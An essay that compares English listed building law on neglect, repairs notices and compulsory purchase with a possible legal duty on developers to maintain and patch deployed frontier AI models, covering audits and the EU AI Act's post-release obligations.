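# What UK listed building law suggests for a legal duty to maintain deployed AI models

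## Listed buildings, deployed AI models and what maintaining each involves

In the United Kingdom, a listed building is one on a statutory list of buildings of special architectural or historic interest. Its owner cannot freely alter or demolish it. Public authorities can intervene when it decays, and they have considerable control over the materials and techniques used to repair it. Developers of advanced AI models face a problem that seems similar at first: many people come to depend on a model after its release, and some of its faults emerge only then. Could the law impose a maintenance duty on those developers, meaning a legal obligation to keep a deployed AI system in a defined safe condition? Should it also prescribe how they patch and audit the system? Prescribed methods would give developers something definite to follow and inspectors something definite to check, but they could also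 tie everyone to outdated practices.

No general rule in England requires owners of listed buildings to keep them in good repair, and the government's statutory guidance, *The upkeep and repair of historic buildings* (2022), begins by stating that owners are under "no specific duty" to do so. Authorities can intervene once a building has deteriorated so far that its preservation may be at risk. They can carry out emergency works on an unused building and charge the owner, or serve a notice specifying the repairs they consider necessary, with compulsory purchase as the last step.

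An owner who leaves a listed building's gutters blocked is not in breach of any general duty of repair, though councils do not always put it that way to the public. Camden Council's *Maintenance and building works of listed buildings* tells owners that maintenance is their responsibility. That is fair as a practical warning, since nobody else is likely to do the work and the council may eventually send the owner a bill.

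A duty binds everyone it covers from the first day, whether or not an official is watching, while a power has no effect until an authority has found the building, judged its condition and decided to spend money and staff time on it. A maintenance duty on AI developers would therefore go further than listed building law does, and its supporters cannot cite English practice as proof that a general duty works.

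Control over materials is also narrower than people often assume. It applies to owners in two ways, through the consent that certain works need and through the works that an authority specifies in a notice, and both operate building by building. The English system therefore offers a drafter some tested elements but no complete template. Anyone comparing listed buildings with AI models has to draw on two separate bodies of law and evidence.

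### How listing works

The *Planning (Listed Buildings and Conservation Areas) Act 1990* governs listed buildings in England. Historic England, the public body that advises the government on heritage, assesses a building after a survey or a request from an individual and recommends whether to list it. The Secretary of State for Culture, Media and Sport then decides, as Bristol City Council explains in *How buildings get listed*.

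Listed buildings fall into three grades. *Listed buildings* (Williams, 2026), a guide for surveyors, cites Historic England's estimates that about 2.5% are Grade I, for buildings of exceptional interest; about 5.8% are Grade II*, for particularly important buildings "of more than special interest"; and the remaining 91.7% or so are Grade II. The level of legal protection is the same for all three, but the grade affects who looks at a proposal. Under the procedure in Bristol City Council's *Apply for listed building consent*, cases involving Grade I and Grade II* buildings go to Historic England for expert advice and take longer.

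Historic England's *A Guide for Owners of Listed Buildings* estimates that England has around 500,000 listed buildings. Nobody knows the exact number, partly because it is unclear what to count. For example, Bath's Royal Crescent, a curved terrace of separate houses, is a single listing. Protection covers a building's interior and exterior, and usually its older outbuildings. The list entry is a poor guide to which interior features matter because, as Williams notes, the surveyors of the 1960s and 1970s rarely got inside. A staircase may have full protection even if the entry doesn't mention it.

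An owner also cannot get a building taken off the list by neglecting it, at least in Wales, where the official note on *Section 76 — Duty to maintain and publish list of buildings* rules out poor condition and the cost of repair as grounds for removal. Section 76 is part of the 2023 Act under which Wales lists buildings. Scotland lists them under a 1997 Act, cited in Historic Environment Scotland's *What is a listed building?*, and Northern Ireland under a 2011 planning Act, according to the Department for Communities' *The Listing Process for historic buildings*. England is the main example below.

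The main effect of listing is to require listed building consent for certain works. Section 7 of the 1990 Act forbids anyone to demolish a listed building, or to alter or extend it "in any manner which would affect its character", without authorisation. The owner applies for consent to the local planning authority, usually the council. In Bristol a decision takes up to eight weeks, or 13 for a major proposal. An owner who is refused consent can appeal within six months to the housing secretary. A different minister decides which buildings are listed.

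Carrying out works without the required consent is a crime. Williams stresses that the client or adviser who ordered the works is liable, as well as the builder who did them. The authority can also make the owner reverse the works.

Ordinary upkeep mostly falls outside this procedure, because like-for-like repair, which matches the original in material, method and appearance, does not generally need consent. Historic England's *Making Changes to Heritage Assets* (2025) is slightly more cautious, saying that minor repairs are "unlikely" to need consent if they use the same materials and techniques and leave the building's significance intact. Deciding whether a repair qualifies still takes some judgement. Williams notes that it may be hard to establish that a new mortar mix exactly reproduces the old one, and advises owners to get the authority's agreement in writing before they start.

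All of these rules restrict people who want to carry out works on a building. Section 7 does not require an owner to carry out repairs, and the rules about matching tiles and mortar apply only once somebody proposes works or an authority serves a notice.

### Frontier models, weights and deployed systems

A general-purpose AI model learns from a very large number of examples to produce text, images or computer code, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections between the model's many small processing units. Once training has fixed the weights, they determine how the model responds. No single line in the file of weights holds a fact such as the safe dose of paracetamol, so engineers cannot look it up there.

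Developers also cannot easily start again with a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI capabilities and risks, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first main stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A developer that discovers a fault therefore has a strong reason to repair its existing model.

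The most capable of these models are usually called "frontier" models, and a law that used the term would need to define it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts general-purpose models and systems as frontier if their performance is no more than a year behind the best. This standard is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, while millions of people are still using it.

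Those people usually use a system built around a model, rather than the model alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A deployed system is a model in use together with its instructions, filters, tools and monitoring. The instructions are text that the developer gives the model before the user's input. Filters detect and block harmful material going in or out. Tools let the model do things such as search the web, and monitoring lets the developer learn what happens in use.

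A fault may lie in any of these parts. A patch is any change a developer makes to a deployed system to correct a fault, whether to the weights or to what surrounds them. Rewording an instruction and adding a filter are both patches. Developers commonly change the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. They can also connect the model to an outside database of recent facts without changing the weights.

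Rollback means returning a model to an earlier version. It can remove a fault introduced by the latest update, but not one that was already in the earlier version, and it brings back any faults the update fixed. A developer can roll back only the systems it still runs, so a company that has published its model's weights cannot roll back the copies on other people's machines.

An audit is an examination by somebody independent of the developer. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on secure access to non-public information. A developer's own tests, however thorough, are not an audit, and Brundage and colleagues bluntly criticise companies for "checking their own homework". They also want auditors to examine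 how the company secures its information and makes decisions about safety, whereas a buildings inspector has no real need to examine how an owner manages anything other than the building.

### A leaking roof and a dangerous answer

Suppose frost has cracked a dozen clay tiles on a listed farmhouse in Suffolk, and rain is coming through a bedroom ceiling. Suppose also that a chatbot has started telling some users they can safely take two medicines together when the combination is dangerous. Both are plausible. *Roof Coverings* (2024), guidance from Babergh and Mid Suffolk district councils, lists frost, wind and weathering among the usual causes of tile damage. Brundage and colleagues name false medical information among the failures that frontier developers already need to prevent. In each case somebody has to notice the fault, decide what to do, do the work and check the result, and a maintenance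 duty has to assign each of those jobs to someone.

The family in the farmhouse notice the leak because they get wet, and they have the most reason to fix it. The chatbot's user may not notice a wrong answer about medicines, since it can read as smoothly as a right one, and a person harmed by it may never connect the harm with the answer. The developer is better placed to see a pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers gathering user feedback and tracking measures of performance after release, but they will see a pattern only if somebody has thought to look for that kind of error.

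As a rule of thumb, Babergh and Mid Suffolk councils tell owners that patch repairs in matching materials need no consent if they cover no more than half of one roof slope. Larger repairs need consent, as does stripping a slope and re-laying the same tiles. The owner of the farmhouse can therefore arrange a small repair immediately, though the councils prefer owners to call them first. If the roofer finds that most of the slope has failed, the planning authority decides whether the repair can go ahead.

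The chatbot's developer has more options and ordinarily has nobody outside the company to ask for permission. It could add an instruction telling the model to refer questions about combining medicines to a pharmacist. It could also filter out such answers, fine-tune the model on correct ones, or roll back last week's update if the problem began there. These changes differ in cost, speed and side effects. A broad filter might stop the dangerous answer but also block many harmless questions about cough syrup. The developer has no equivalent of the half-a-slope rule for deciding which of these changes is small enough to make on its own authority.

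Any competent roofer can replace a dozen tiles on a listed building, including one the council sends. But if a developer has kept a model's weights private, only its own staff can change them to fix a fault, unless the developer gives someone else access.

The next heavy rain will show whether the roof repair has worked, and no official needs to see a repair this small. For the chatbot, a correct answer to the question that first exposed the fault proves little, because another user will word the question differently or mention a different pair of drugs. The developer has to test a range of wordings and decide how many failures it can accept. An outside auditor could repeat the tests, but Brundage and colleagues report that developers who grant access to non-public information typically do so under one-off contracts and can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.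 A surveyor's report on a roof also stays accurate for longer than a sound audit finding, which they warn may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it and users change their habits.

A roofer repairing a listed building aims to put the roof back as it was, so the old tiles serve as the specification and an official can compare a new tile with an old one. A developer patches an AI model to change how it behaves, because the original behaviour was the fault. Rolling back to an earlier version is the closest equivalent to like-for-like repair, but it helps only if that version was sound. For any other patch, a law that prescribes methods would need a standard other than matching the original.

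## How a neglected listed building gets repaired, and how often it does

A council conservation officer in England who spots slipped slates, or a shrub growing out of a chimney, will usually write to the owner, ask to look inside and suggest repairs. Councils seldom start with a legal notice. *Stopping the Rot* (Guy and Lewis, 2016), a Historic England guide to enforcement, urges councils to make contact early, because the longer repairs wait, the more they cost and the more old fabric is lost. If the owner ignores the letters, the council may use increasingly intrusive powers, up to compulsory purchase.

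Before it can threaten action, the council needs to know who has an interest in the property and what condition it is in. It can require anyone with an interest to say who else has one, usually within 21 days, and failing to answer is a crime. Section 88 of the 1990 Act also lets its officers enter a building to check whether the owner is keeping it in proper repair, even though the owner has no duty to do so. They must give 24 hours' written notice if somebody occupies the building, and they need a magistrates' warrant to force their way in, which Guy and Lewis say they can usually get quickly.

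### Warnings and emergency works

The mildest formal step comes from general planning law. Section 215 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 covers any land or building whose condition harms the "amenity" of the area, a loose term for how pleasant a place is. The council can serve a notice requiring the owner or occupier to fix the problem, which takes effect at least 28 days after it is served. Ignoring the notice is a crime, and the council can also do the work itself, known as "works in default", and recover the cost. Section 215 applies to churches in use, which notices under the Planning (Listed Buildings and Conservation Areas) Act 1990 generally do not. But it mostly deals with what passers-by can see, and an appeal suspends the notice, so it is little help when a roof is about to fall in.

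Under section 54 of the *Planning (Listed Buildings and Conservation Areas) Act 1990*, a council can carry out urgent works on a neglected listed building itself. It must first give the owner an urgent works notice, which describes the works and gives at least seven days' warning but does not order the owner to do anything. Many owners use that time to start the works themselves. Guy and Lewis describe a derelict London terrace, unlisted but brought within section 54 by a minister's direction, whose owner had 14 days to act. On the fourteenth day the council's contractor and the owner's arrived together, and the council's contractor withdrew.

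Government guidance in *The upkeep and repair of historic buildings* limits urgent works to emergency repairs, such as those that keep a building weatherproof, standing and safe from thieves, and these should be the minimum necessary. Typical works include clearing gutters, propping a wall, adding a temporary roof and opening windows by 25 millimetres to dry damp rooms. Guy and Lewis suggest aiming for works that last at least a year, because a cheaper fix that fails every few months may cost more in the end.

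In England the council can work only on parts of the building that are not in use. It can repair the empty floors above a shop, or a small house that the owner uses only to store unwanted things, but a warehouse that staff visit now and then to fetch goods counts as occupied. Roofs are a problem because many of the worst leaks begin there, but Guy and Lewis think a court might treat the roof of a half-empty building as in use, since it also shelters the used rooms.

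Parliament has voted to remove this restriction in England. Section 104 of the *Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023* would let councils carry out urgent works on any part of a listed building, including the parts in use, but ministers had not brought it into force as of 7 January 2026. Wales relaxed its rule in 2016, allowing urgent works in an occupied home if they do not interfere unreasonably with the people living there.

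Section 55 lets the council bill the owner after the works. The owner then has 28 days to object to the Secretary of State on the grounds that works were unnecessary for the building's preservation, that temporary supports stayed up unreasonably long, that the sum is unreasonable, or that paying it would cause hardship. A successful hardship objection may leave the council to pay, so the government advises councils in its guidance to consider the owner's finances before they start.

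The bill starts as the owner's personal debt, although the council can apply to the county court to secure it against the property. Section 104 would simplify this too by making the bill a local land charge, which attaches to the property. If the owner cannot be traced, the council will probably bear the cost.

A dispute in Swansea in the late 1990s tested how far an owner can challenge a council's view that works are urgent. The council served a notice, carried out the works and asked the owners to pay. The owners appealed, and the Secretary of State for Wales decided that all the works were necessary to preserve the building but only some had been urgent. The council went to court and won the whole sum. According to Guy and Lewis, the ruling means that a council can act if it believes at the time that the works are urgent, and an owner can successfully challenge that belief only by showing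 that no reasonable authority could have held it.

Section 55 lets an owner object that works were unnecessary but does not mention urgency, which helps to explain the result. The court also accepted that councils have to answer hard questions quickly. An AI regulator dealing with a fault in a live system would want the same latitude, because it too would be acting before anyone had established all the facts. English law can give councils this latitude partly because the works are so limited. A power to order extensive retraining of a model on a reasonable suspicion would be much greater.

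### Repairs notices and compulsory purchase

An urgent works notice is a temporary measure, so for lasting repair the council can serve a repairs notice under section 48, specifying the works it considers "reasonably necessary for the proper preservation" of the building. These can include work on the roof structure, chimneys, floors, plaster and staircases, and the replacement of missing services. Guy and Lewis want the notice to specify matching materials and methods as far as practicable. The council can serve a repairs notice even if the building is occupied. Unlike with urgent works, it need not consider what the owner can afford when it draws up the list.

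Naming the works so fully gives the owner something definite to do or dispute. It also requires somebody to inspect the building and write the schedule, often with an engineer's help. Poor drafting can invalidate the notice and any compulsory purchase that depends on it. Officers supply this detail by looking at one building at a time, so Parliament did not have to specify the repairs each building needs.

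In *Robbins v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1989), the House of Lords held that "preservation" has its ordinary meaning, as opposed to "restoration", and that a council may look back to the building's condition when it was listed when deciding what repairs to require. If a house lost its porch in 1950, was listed in 1972 and lost a chimney in 1995, a repairs notice could require the owner to rebuild the chimney but not the porch. The government's guidance allows one apparent exception, for a fault that already existed at listing but now threatens the rest of the building. If the roof was leaking in 1972, the council can still require the owner to mend it to save the rooms below.

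*Robbins* gives both sides a fixed reference, the building's condition when it was listed, but someone has to know what that condition was. For many interiors, as the first section explained, nobody recorded it. Guy and Lewis tell officers to take comprehensive dated photographs, which help with later disputes but cannot replace a missing record from the 1970s. An AI developer is better placed because it can save the exact weights, instructions and filters in use on the day of release, and a maintenance duty could require it to do so. The saved copy would settle arguments about what had changed, but not about whether the system was safe to begin with. *Robbins* does not help a drafter with that second question.

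The council cannot carry out the works in a repairs notice itself. If the owner does not take reasonable steps, the council's remedy is to buy the building under section 47, but it must wait at least two months after serving the notice before starting the purchase. Guy and Lewis think that within those two months a council can usually expect steps such as written confirmation that the owner will comply, a timetable and a letter instructing a contractor. An owner cannot appeal against the notice itself, but one who thinks half the works are excessive can do the other half and, once purchase proceedings begin, has 28 days to ask the magistrates to halt them. By then the court will want to see that the owner has done preservation work, not just promised it.

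The Secretary of State must confirm the compulsory purchase and must be satisfied that money and other resources will be available for the repairs. Councils therefore try to find a new owner first, often a building preservation trust (a charity that rescues historic buildings), and pass the property on as soon as they acquire it. Without a plan for the building, compulsory purchase would leave it derelict in public ownership.

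Compensation normally follows market value, and the valuer assumes that the owner could have obtained consent to alter or extend the building. Under section 50, if the owner deliberately let the building decay to justify demolishing it and redeveloping the site, the valuer must instead assume that nobody would get permission to redevelop, or consent for anything beyond works to restore the building and keep it in proper repair. This "minimum compensation" excludes the profit the owner hoped to make. Councils find it hard to use, though, because a building's dereliction does not prove what the owner intended. Guy and Lewis point to evidence such as repeated applications to demolish, dubious claims that repair would be uneconomic, and damage that looks designed to speed up the decay.

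Guy and Lewis call the chance of eventual compulsory acquisition "very small", and say that the pressure on an owner to repair or sell increases the further the council takes the process.

### Twelve years at a Gloucestershire farmhouse

One of their case studies, a Grade II timber-framed former farmhouse in Gloucestershire, shows that these steps fit together less neatly over time than the statute suggests. The council identified the building as at risk in 1998. It offered the owner a grant towards repairing the timber frame, but the owner did not take it up. In 2002 a fire in the attic left the house uninhabitable and open to the weather.

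The council wrote letters explaining its powers, then formally demanded details of the ownership, which got a response. The owner claimed to have no money, and the insurance fell well short of the cost of a full repair. The conservation officer went to the insurer instead and got a temporary roof of corrugated plastic, which stabilised the building for three years while the owner tried to sell it.

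In February 2006 a contractor demolished much of the front and one or more gable walls without consent. Building control officers used their powers to have scaffolding with a protective roof put up. In March the council decided to prosecute the owner and the contractor, and served an injunction to prevent further works. Magistrates later fined the contractor £8,000. After waiting eight months for the owner to arrange repairs or a sale, the council issued a listed building enforcement notice, which requires unauthorised works to be reversed. The owner appealed in March 2007 and lost in January 2008, but the decision gave them until April 2009 to comply.

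In November 2008 the scaffolding company removed its scaffolding because it had not been paid. This time the council acted quickly. It served an urgent works notice requiring new scaffolding within seven days and set aside £35,500 in case it had to intervene. The owner put up scaffolding of the wrong design, so the council paid to have it adapted and completed, and the building was secure within four weeks.

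The council also considered relying on its existing enforcement notice. Failure to comply would have been a crime, but officers could see that the owner could not pay for the repairs and that prosecution "would achieve little". The enforcement notice also did not cover all the fire damage. In March 2009 the council served a repairs notice that did, and sent copies to the estate agent and possible buyers. Two months later the owner had not acted. In June the District Valuer, who values property for public bodies, put the house at £110,000 to £120,000, and the council used the figure to dispel any hope of a higher price. A new owner bought it in August, the council got its money back, and the repairs were finished in 2010.

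Despite a prosecution, an injunction and three kinds of notice, the house stood damaged for eight years after the fire. The turning point was a realistic valuation, followed by a buyer who could afford the work. The repairs notice helped by making everyone, including buyers, take the cost of repair seriously. The council served it eleven years after first identifying the building as at risk, and the sale followed within five months. An earlier notice might have saved years, but it might also have deterred buyers before the council had the scaffolding, schedule and valuation in place.

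Another case in the guide involved a group of listed buildings in a Lincolnshire market town, known to be at risk since 1990. The minister confirmed their compulsory purchase in 2003, and the last dispute, over compensation and legal costs, ended 20 years after the buildings were first found to be at risk. At a former Co-operative building in Dewsbury, the owner's employees physically stopped the council from putting up scaffolding, so the council served a repairs notice and went on to compulsory purchase. These cases were chosen to teach officers how to handle hard disputes, so they are weak evidence of how long an ordinary one lasts.

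### How often the powers lead to repairs

The main national figures come from research in 2011 by English Heritage, which then had the role Historic England has now. Guy and Lewis report its finding that councils did not have to serve 60% of the urgent works notices they had approved, because the owner did the works or sold the building first. The share for repairs notices was 69%. Of the buildings that received an urgent works notice, 87% received only one.

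These numbers are impressive given that the action is often just a letter. They support the view that the powers are effective mainly as threats, and the London terrace and the Gloucestershire sale both fit that pattern. A threat depends on the owner believing it, and Guy and Lewis warn that a council can ruin its credibility by issuing too many warnings without following up.

However, these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. They cover only buildings for which a council approved a notice, so they omit neglected buildings that the council did not know about or decided not to pursue. They count a sale as a success, though the buyer may also neglect the building. They also have no comparison group, so some of these owners might have done the work without a notice.

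English Heritage found that owners complied with 32% of repairs notices fully enough that no further action was needed. If that is a share of the notices councils actually served, then out of every 100 they approved, 69 never needed serving, about 10 led to compliance after service, and about 21 left the building dependent on further pressure, a sale or compulsory purchase. The owners in that last group presumably cannot pay or have calculated that waiting is cheaper.

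Liverpool offers better local evidence, because the council counted the buildings it started with. Its programme, which began in 2007, used section 215 against shabby buildings in the Ropewalks, an old merchants' quarter. Thirty-eight buildings warranted action, and over two years owners repaired 25 of them to an acceptable standard, more often after the second warning letter than the first. The council then extended the approach to its 35 conservation areas. From 2009 it took informal action in 70 cases and had to serve only eight statutory notices. Two of those notices led to successful prosecutions, and both buildings passed to new owners.

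About two-thirds of the Ropewalks buildings were repaired without much expensive surveying or litigation. But the city was also promoting the area for creative businesses and leisure, which gave owners a commercial reason to spend money on their buildings. The same letters might prompt fewer repairs in a town with little demand for the space.

The government has not supplied the missing national evidence. In March 2026 an MP asked what assessment ministers had made of how well urgent works and repairs notices keep Grade II listed rural pubs in sound condition. The minister Ian Murray replied in April that "No such assessment has been made" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Houses*, 2026). The question was narrow, but it concerned a common kind of listed building and the two main powers for dealing with neglect.

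A maintenance duty for AI should require the regulator to record every warning, the fault behind it, the developer's response and the result of a later test. Within a few years, people could use those records to judge whether the duty worked. English heritage law has included powers to deal with neglected listed buildings since at least 1990, but people still can't properly judge whether those powers work.

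### What the Heritage at Risk Register leaves out

People often use the Heritage at Risk Register instead, a list of threatened sites that Historic England publishes every November. Kennedy (2026), in *Charles Dickens’ writing chalet and Hastings Castle added to list*, reports that the latest edition has 4,991 entries, with 197 added in the year and 85 removed because someone had found a solution. A year earlier, Historic England's *Heritage at Risk* (2025) gave 4,891 entries, with 138 additions and 129 removals "for positive reasons". Additions rose by more than two-fifths between the two editions, and these removals fell by about a third.

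Last year's figure plus the additions and minus the removals comes to 5,003, which is 12 more than the published total. The removals are those made "for positive reasons", and entries can presumably also leave the register for other reasons, such as mergers between entries or the loss of a site, which may explain the difference. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to treat changes in the total as a measure of rescue and decay alone.

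A much larger problem is that the register leaves out most listed buildings. Outside London it generally excludes Grade II buildings, by far the largest grade, unless they are places of worship. The Gloucestershire farmhouse is among those excluded. A council there could double its enforcement work on ordinary houses, shops and barns, and the national total might not change.

The register also includes many entries on which councils cannot serve an urgent works or repairs notice, such as parks, battlefields and shipwrecks. Of the 138 entries added in 2025, 58 were places of worship, and councils cannot serve either notice on a church in use if its denomination has kept its exemption from listed building controls. They also cannot serve either notice on scheduled monuments, which are mostly archaeological sites and ruins under separate legal protection.

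Buildings also enter the at-risk register for reasons other than neglect. Hastings Castle, which was added in 2026, is threatened by storms and coastal erosion. Hall's Croft in Stratford-upon-Avon was already closed for conservation work when a car reversed into it. Buildings are rescued in different ways too. Kennedy describes a pair of Georgian houses in London that Tottenham Hotspur Football Club converted into studios and galleries with lottery money, and Historic England lists grants as one reason buildings come off the register.

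The register does not record cases where a council's warning letter persuades an owner to mend a roof before the building qualifies for entry. A rise in entries could mean more decay or more thorough surveying. Historic Environment Scotland has paused the equivalent Scottish register, so there is no current Scottish series to compare with the English one.

### Staff, public owners and the 2026 committee report

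Enforcement takes a lot of skilled work per building. Officers must inspect and photograph the building, trace its owners, write a schedule of repairs, get approval, find a contractor and defend the bill. A repairs notice may also require a valuer, a structural engineer and a future buyer. In 2007, a London council abandoned the compulsory purchase of a derelict Victorian villa because of the possible cost of buying and repairing it. The council succeeded in 2010, when a building preservation trust could bring in money from other sources.

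Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for more planning officers to unlock historic buildings for housing* that council leaders called in July 2026 for more investment in planning and conservation officers, who do this kind of work. The leaders argued mainly that it would lead to new homes, which probably persuades the Treasury more than the need for repairs.

The same day, 13 July, the House of Commons published the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Protecting built heritage* (2026). The committee held five evidence sessions and heard from 26 witnesses, according to the conservation officers' professional body, IHBC (2026). Beyond the Vote's *Protecting built heritage* (2026) summarises the main findings as financial pressures, workforce shortages, weak planning systems and poor governance of public assets. The committee wanted comprehensive data collection and a housing strategy that prioritises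 reusing old buildings, which it thought could provide up to 670,000 homes. The government's reply was due by 14 September.

Weak planning systems and staff shortages directly affect enforcement. Where enforcement depends on a council's initiative, it will be stronger in a district with a conservation team than in one without, and owners can work out which kind of district they live in. Historic Houses' *New report on ‘Protecting Built Heritage’ from CMS Committee*, a response from the association for independently owned historic houses, highlights the committee's finding that the planning system is complex and inconsistent. A duty to maintain AI models could be similarly hard to enforce if central government gave the regulator too few people who could test a frontier model.

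Some public owners face weaker enforcement than private ones. A council cannot serve an urgent works notice on the Crown, which includes government departments, though it can serve one on a private leaseholder of Crown land. Guy and Lewis think a repairs notice on Crown land is also unlikely to be possible, since compulsory purchase could not normally follow. When a council neglects its own listed building, it is also the body that would usually serve the notice. Ministers can step in through Historic England, and government guidance lists council ownership among the exceptional situations in which they might.

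The witness list in *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that the committee questioned Mark Chivers, the Government Chief Property Officer, in February 2026. *Protecting Built Heritage Inquiry* (Squire and Kenyatta, 2026), a letter from Historic England's two chief executives, reports "productive early discussions" with the Cabinet Office about managing and selling historic buildings on the government estate. Such talks are welcome, but they would not count as enforcement against a private owner. If government departments run their own AI systems, a drafter will have to decide whether the maintenance duty binds them and who would enforce it.

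### Should owners have a duty of repair?

Some people would like to replace this reliance on council initiative with a statutory duty of care, requiring every owner of a listed building to keep it in reasonable repair. The best argument for such a duty is that it would apply as soon as neglect began. Urgent works are for emergencies, and Guy and Lewis advise councils to consider a repairs notice once neglect has built up to the point of potential serious harm. A blocked gutter may take years to rot a roof, and during that time repair is cheap but the council has little power to insist on it, particularly if someone lives in the house. Section 215 may cover the gutter if it looks bad enough from the street.

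Under a duty to maintain, responsible owners would also know what the law required, and buyers would check the state of repair more carefully because they would be taking on a legal obligation. The duty would end the odd position in which an owner commits a crime by removing a historic staircase without consent but can usually let water destroy it with no legal penalty.

Ministers could have proposed a duty of care in the draft Heritage Protection Bill they published in 2008, but they left it out, and the bill never became law. A general obligation on hundreds of thousands of owners would have been politically difficult whatever its merits, so the omission does not prove that ministers thought a duty would fail.

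Owners' representatives agree that intervention comes too late, but they draw a different conclusion. In *New report*, written for Historic Houses, Fox (2026) reports that too many heritage buildings reach a crisis before help arrives, and calls for more to be done to protect independently owned heritage. Historic Houses represents owners, so it was unlikely to ask for a new way of prosecuting them, but the cases in the enforcement guide support its point about money. The Gloucestershire owner had no funds, and a duty of repair would not have provided any. Some buildings cost more to repair than they are worth afterwards, a gap that conservationists call the "conservation deficit". If no buyer will cover that gap, a legal duty puts the owner in breach without getting the building repaired.

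Whether a building is in use also affects whether it gets repaired. A family living in a house sees the damp and has a reason to stop it, while an empty warehouse can rot for a decade before anyone sees the damage. The committee's preference for reuse reflects this, as do the rescues that depended on a new use as much as on a notice.

On this evidence, a duty of care would help most with owners who can afford repairs but don't want to pay for them. It might also push owners without money to sell sooner, and a sale is what eventually saved the farmhouse. It would achieve very little by itself for buildings that nobody can repair without a subsidy. A legislator introducing the duty would have to fund the hard cases or exempt them, and a broad hardship exemption could bring back much of the case-by-case judgement that the duty was meant to replace.

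The argument about money is weaker for frontier AI, because a developer that cannot afford to maintain an old model can usually switch it off, whereas the owner of a listed building cannot normally avoid the cost of repair by demolishing it. If the model is dangerous, the regulator may welcome the shutdown. But switching it off is a poorer solution when a hospital or business has built its work around the model, or when other people are running copies from published weights.

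## What the law already requires of AI developers after release

The owner of the Gloucestershire farmhouse had no general duty to repair it, but the developer of a frontier model already has continuing duties after release, most of them under laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026. These are mainly duties to monitor, assess and report. A drafter has to work out how close they come to a duty to repair, because a new law that only repeated them would add paperwork without getting anything fixed.

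Suppose the developer of the chatbot that gives dangerous advice about medicines has just found the fault. Which laws, if any, would require the developer to correct the answers, and how soon?

### The EU AI Act and models with systemic risk

The AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. It requires little of most developers of general-purpose models after release. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content as the duties shared by all developers of these models.

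Developers have more duties if their model carries "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to things such as public health and safety. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for these developers, assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

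Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", and they must keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. These rules cover hosted models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies however the developer brings it to market.

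These duties began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The EU's 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, still lists August 2025 as the start of the general-purpose rules and August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

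The duty to "mitigate" is the closest Article 55 comes to a duty of repair, and it covers only systemic risks. The wrong answer about medicines would probably fall outside it, because weaker models also make mistakes about drugs and the risk is therefore hard to call specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A regulator could argue that an ordinary error becomes a public health problem when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, but it would have to establish this before it could require a correction.

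### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice is voluntary. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, and those who don't must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Code's safety chapter covers what happens after release in far more detail than the Act does.

Signatories must monitor a model once it is on the market, including inside any chatbot or other system they run. They must consider the methods the chapter suggests, such as collecting user feedback, opening anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find faults and watching public forums, but no single method is compulsory. They must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model.

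Each signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that explanation no longer holds. Those grounds could include a serious incident, a new use of the model, access to additional tools, or better tests showing that the original assessment was materially wrong. A model can therefore need reassessment because testing has improved, even if the model itself has not changed.

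If the signatory itself changes the model in a way that undermines the explanation, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. This is the closest thing in AI law to listed building consent, except that the developer decides whether its own change is large enough to count. The rule should not delay a narrow patch for the medicines fault, but it could delay one that retrained the model heavily enough to change its capabilities. The chapter has no express fast track for urgent repairs of that size.

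Signatories must also update the report at least every six months, but only for their most capable models on the market. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. They can therefore stop the six-monthly updates for an older model once its successor is released, even if millions of people still use it, although they must still monitor it and respond to new evidence. A maintenance duty would need to put more emphasis on older models, because developers have less commercial reason to look after them.

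The deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved. It must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. It has 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

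If a user died after following the chatbot's advice, the signatory would have ten days to report the death. The first report must include what, "if anything", it has done or intends to do in response. A later report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the death. Signatories are also expected to address serious incidents "as appropriate", but the chapter sets no deadline for doing so. A signatory could therefore file every report on time without having corrected the chatbot's advice.

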